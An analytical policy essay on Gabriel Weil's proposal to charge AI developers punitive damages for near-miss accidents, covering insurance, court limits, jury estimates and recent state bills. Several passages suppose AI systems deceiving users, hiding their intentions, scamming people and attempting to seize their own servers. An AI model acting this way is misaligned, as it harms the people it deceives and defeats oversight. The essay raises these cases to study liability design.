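| More frequent accidents | $500 million | 50 | $20 million | $10 million | 0.5:1 |

In the original example, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation is in the single digits, which the Supreme Court usually accepts. If the ratio were 50:1, limiting punitive damages to nine times compensation would leave the developer paying for only 18% of the uninsurable risk. A one-to-one limit would leave it paying for 20% even in the original example. A limit therefore weakens the scheme most when a minor accident is the only warning of a very large danger.

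Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to approve punitive damages many times larger than compensation, but notes that some precedents support them. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* is a bigger problem for Weil, because it bars punishment for harm to people outside the case, who would be nearly all of a catastrophe's victims. Only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Weil would award a trial participant $20 million, but if a $1 trillion disaster fell evenly on eight billion people, the participant's share would be $125, and a 0.2% chance of losing that is an expected loss of 25 cents.

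Weil told AXRP that a statute might satisfy much of the Court's concern about fair notice, because developers would know the rule in advance. This answers that concern well, but it doesn't address *Williams*. Thomas Colby's reading of the case suggests that a legislature might do better to call the payment a regulatory charge. Weil would also send part of each award to an AI safety fund. If the state ran the fund, a developer could argue that the constitutional ban on excessive fines applied.

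### Why Weil would drop the malice requirement

A developer can follow every established safety practice, without malice or recklessness, and still release a system that poses an enormous risk, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. Weil wants developers to pay for the risks they impose, and compensatory damages fall short of that whether or not anyone behaved despicably. Polinsky and Shavell reached a similar conclusion about wrongdoers who escape liability.

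Ordinary negligence law wouldn't be enough either. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer left out a standard precaution but not whether it should have released the system at all. He therefore wants courts to classify the development of such systems as abnormally dangerous, so that a developer would owe compensation no matter how careful it had been.

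Removing the malice requirement could also make developers more willing to investigate danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of negligence suits may discourage companies from studying or documenting their models' risks. Under Weil's rule, victims wouldn't need an incriminating memo to obtain punitive damages. The developer's knowledge would still affect the amount, but *N* also includes what the developer reasonably should have known, so ignorance would help it less.

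A drawback of Weil's proposal is that a developer could owe $100 million as "punishment" without having done anything blameworthy. Weil recognises that this troubles people who think punitive damages should express society's disapproval. The award would be a charge for imposing risk rather than a punishment, and a legislature could reasonably rename it.

Trout objects that the proposal would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and would require a major change to all of tort law. Weil largely agrees about the size of the change. He thinks state courts have the power to make it but probably won't, and notes that they never adopted Polinsky and Shavell's approach. Legislatures could act instead, but their tort reforms have almost always made it harder to sue. His best hope is that a future political demand for action on AI will make liability seem mild compared with a ban or a pause.

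Weil's proposal would also require almost every state to change its wrongful death law, which generally doesn't count the value of a life to the person who dies. Taken literally, the law would set damages for quick and painless human extinction at zero. Weil doubts that any court would be that literal, but he wants statutes to count the lost lives. At $10 million each, roughly the figure American regulators use, eight billion deaths would come to $80 quadrillion. A one in a million chance of extinction would then add $80 billion to *N*, even without counting future generations.

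### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the amount of cover. The developer could deploy the model if it found a policy it could afford, or if its investors put up enough money for it to insure itself. Weil said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that the requirement might also have to apply to training and to models that a developer uses only internally.

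Weil, like Trout, wants insurance to restrain overconfident developers, and van der Merwe and colleagues share the worry about overconfidence. Weil gave the example of Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, didn't really believe in the risk of extinction. An insurer has reason to be more cautious, because it loses money if it sets its premiums too low.

Weil's reasoning in his reply to van der Merwe and colleagues depends on the compulsory policy covering punitive damages, though he does not expressly say that it would. He worries that "developers and their insurers" will accept too much risk if they are confident that punitive cases are unlikely. An insurer that never paid punitive damages would have no reason to care how likely they were. He also treats the largest insurable loss as the upper limit on a near-miss award.

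Insurance needs to cover punitive damages for near misses because insurers base premiums on the losses they might have to pay. If a $10 billion policy covers only compensation, the insurer will charge for small accidents and for the chance of losing $10 billion in a catastrophe, but not for the other $990 billion of a $1 trillion disaster. If the policy also covers punitive damages for near misses, the premium will reflect part of that remaining risk before the developer releases anything.

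In the original example, five accidents would lead to $100 million in compensation and $500 million in punitive damages. Suppose $200 million of safety work would halve both the accidents and the catastrophic risk. An overconfident developer that expects only one accident thinks it will owe $120 million without the work and $60 million with it, so it skips the work. An insurer that expects five accidents would charge about $600 million without the work and $300 million with it, before overheads. With insurance, the developer would save $100 million overall by doing the work.

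A ban on insuring punitive damages, like California's under *PPG*, would therefore work against the scheme. The threat of an award would still deter a rich developer that understood the danger, but an overconfident developer would ignore it, and a poor one would know that it couldn't pay. Premiums that didn't vary with a developer's risk would also defeat the purpose.

The usual reason for banning insurance of punitive damages is that a wrongdoer should not escape punishment, but this reason is much weaker when the award doesn't depend on wrongdoing. Catherine Sharkey's argument for allowing insurance of awards meant to deter fits Weil's proposal well. A legislature that adopted Weil's proposal could let insurers pay near-miss awards and keep the ban for awards based on malice. It should also decide whether developers can pass these awards on to customers by contract. Otherwise, a customer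 who agreed to cover a developer's liability for everything except wilful misconduct might owe an award against a developer that had been careful.

The option to self-insure is a weakness in the proposal. A developer as rich as Anthropic could meet a large requirement with its own money. No insurer would then check its judgment, and its investors might be as optimistic as its executives.

### Disasters that give no warning

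Weil's scheme works only if near misses, meaning accidents the developer could pay for, are much more likely than catastrophes. He accepts this in Weil (2024) and *The limits of liability*, and he gave an example on *The Cognitive Revolution*. Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 1%, an award of $1 trillion would make the developer bear all of that expected harm. If a near miss is no more likely than the catastrophe, the award would have to be $10 trillion, which nobody could pay.

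The largest catastrophe the scheme can fully account for is the largest payable award multiplied by the number of near misses for each catastrophe. Weil compares 1,000 near misses with only ten. If a developer and its insurer could pay at most $10 billion, the scheme could fully account for a catastrophe of up to $10 trillion with 1,000 near misses, or $100 billion with ten.

Weil points out that if developers expect to pay for accidents and take enough care to prevent them, there may never be an award. A developer may also take the right precautions when it faces only part of the risk, provided they are cheap. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, recalled that Anthropic's filter against dangerous biological requests added only a few percent to computing costs.

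In one kind of near miss, a system might scam people to raise money, then try and fail to take over the servers it runs on. In another, somebody might use a model to make a pathogen that sickens a few people but doesn't spread. But a system clever enough to cause a trillion-dollar disaster may also be good at hiding its intentions, so near misses could be rarest with the most dangerous systems. Weil replies that even a very capable system might act too early or have only a short-term goal. He admits that nobody knows how common such failures would be.

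For systems that give too little warning, Weil would add a regulator that could ask a court to forbid training or deployment. He would want the same for a system with a 5% chance of causing human extinction, since the expected harm alone would be too large to pay for. This concedes a good deal to van der Merwe and colleagues, because someone has to judge whether warnings are likely before anybody knows what the system will do, and Weil doubts that regulators can make that kind of judgment well.

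### Preventing only the small accidents

Suppose tests show that a new model sometimes deceives its users. The developer could cheaply train away the lie it noticed, or it could wait months for better tools to find the cause. Training away the lie might prevent lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely.

Weil's formula partly prevents this. If a developer stops four of the five accidents but leaves the uninsurable risk at $500 million, the remaining plaintiff receives the whole $500 million. The developer saves $80 million in compensation but pays the same punitive damages. But if it stops all five, it pays nothing, even though the risk hasn't changed. The elasticity terms don't change this, because they only divide the award among people who have a claim.

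Labenz also raised the possibility that liability would encourage companies to avoid outside lawsuits by keeping their best models to themselves while they worked towards much more powerful systems. Weil replied that a model can cause accidents inside a company too, and that an insurance requirement could apply before release. The insurance requirement is the stronger answer, because a company's own staff would be the first to learn of an internal accident and might be able to keep it quiet.

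### Can a jury estimate the danger?

Weil suggests estimating *N* by listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system had a 10% chance of being able to cause a $200 billion disaster and a 1% chance of doing so if able. The expected harm would be $200 million. A 2% chance of being able to cause a $300 billion disaster, with a 5% chance of doing so if able, would add $300 million. The total would be $500 million, and counting any dangers missing from the list would raise it.

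The estimate has to reflect what a reasonable developer would have thought when it trained or deployed the system. The accident can help experts decide which dangers to examine, but Weil says they shouldn't raise or lower their probability estimates merely because it happened. Jurors may find it hard to follow that rule just after hearing from the victims.

Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc, to vary widely, and to miss much of the available information. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rely on expert witnesses, and that many of the leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the developers.

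Weil replies that juries don't need to be precise as long as they don't err consistently in one direction, because a developer cares about the average award it expects. He adds that regulators also have to estimate these risks, and to do it before they have seen the system fail. The point about regulators is persuasive. The point about averages is less persuasive while the constitutional limits remain, because they lower high awards without raising low ones. Suppose half of all juries award no punitive damages and half award $200 million, for an average of $100 million. If compensation is $20 million, limiting punitive damages to nine times compensation cuts the high awards to $180 million and the average to $90 million.

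The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a more mechanical rule, which he called "foom liability". A court would count how many danger signs on a list applied and multiply the damages by a fixed factor for each one. With a factor of three, four signs would multiply the damages by 81. This should make awards more predictable, but Weil thinks the list is arbitrary and many of its items aren't simple yes-or-no questions. He would welcome a statutory formula if someone could devise a good one with inputs juries could estimate.

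### Lawyers or safety tests?

Trout also argues that Weil's awards would give developers an "oblique and noisy signal", and that developers might find lawyers a safer investment than safety work. This could well happen. In the insurance example, $200 million of safety work saved $300 million. If a legal team could halve the punitive damages, the same work would save only $175 million ($125 million in punitive damages and $50 million in compensation), which is less than it costs.

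Weil objects to a fee like Trout's because he thinks nobody can judge a system's danger well enough before it is in use. A carbon tax works because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, but two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in safety. He wants a "misalignment tax" on systems that behave in ways their makers didn't intend.

Trout's fee has a clear timing advantage because the developer pays it before training. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a tort case can take years, and that most cases settle before a court makes new law. Weil accepts this and wants legislatures to announce the rules in advance. Insurance would also make the developer pay earlier, but the insurer would have to estimate both the danger and how juries would judge it, while setting a fee requires estimating only the danger.

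### Bills and papers since 2025

Weil has helped write bills with Senator Victoria Gu in Rhode Island and Assemblymember Alex Bores in New York. He said in mid-2025 that neither was likely to pass that year. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would make developers liable when a model injures someone by doing what would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. The rule would apply only if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. Its *H 8052* (2026) likewise makes developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", except for defamation.

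Weil described the bills as establishing strict liability for misaligned systems, not as introducing punitive damages for near misses. He and the legislators also chose not to create new liability for misuse, so a victim of the computer worm would still have to rely on existing law because a criminal intended the harm.

Gilrein (2026), testifying for the technology trade group TechNet, opposed a part of H 8052 that would presume an AI system had the mental state needed for an intentional tort, calling the presumption an unworkable legal fiction because AI systems have no intent. The presumption alone wouldn't meet a punitive damages test like California's, which depends on what the developer's senior people knew and did.

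Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told the state's advisers that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they create, because an insurer has little reason to charge for harm that nobody can sue over. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that if liability expanded, much of the new cover would duplicate insurance that people already have, and the extra cost could leave potential victims worse off even if strict liability made AI safer. This is a serious objection to strict liability for ordinary injuries, but it applies less directly to Weil's punitive damages, which concern disasters that existing insurance couldn't cover.

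Weil still includes punitive damages in his proposal. A notice from Harvard College (2026) for a talk scheduled for February lists them alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a July paper on insuring AI, notes that limiting or barring punitive damages would make liability easier to insure. It also suggests that frontier developers could insure one another through a jointly owned company and sell some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. If those arrangements raised the largest payable loss from $10 billion to $200 billion, ordinary compensation would cover more disasters, leaving fewer for Weil's punitive damages to account for.
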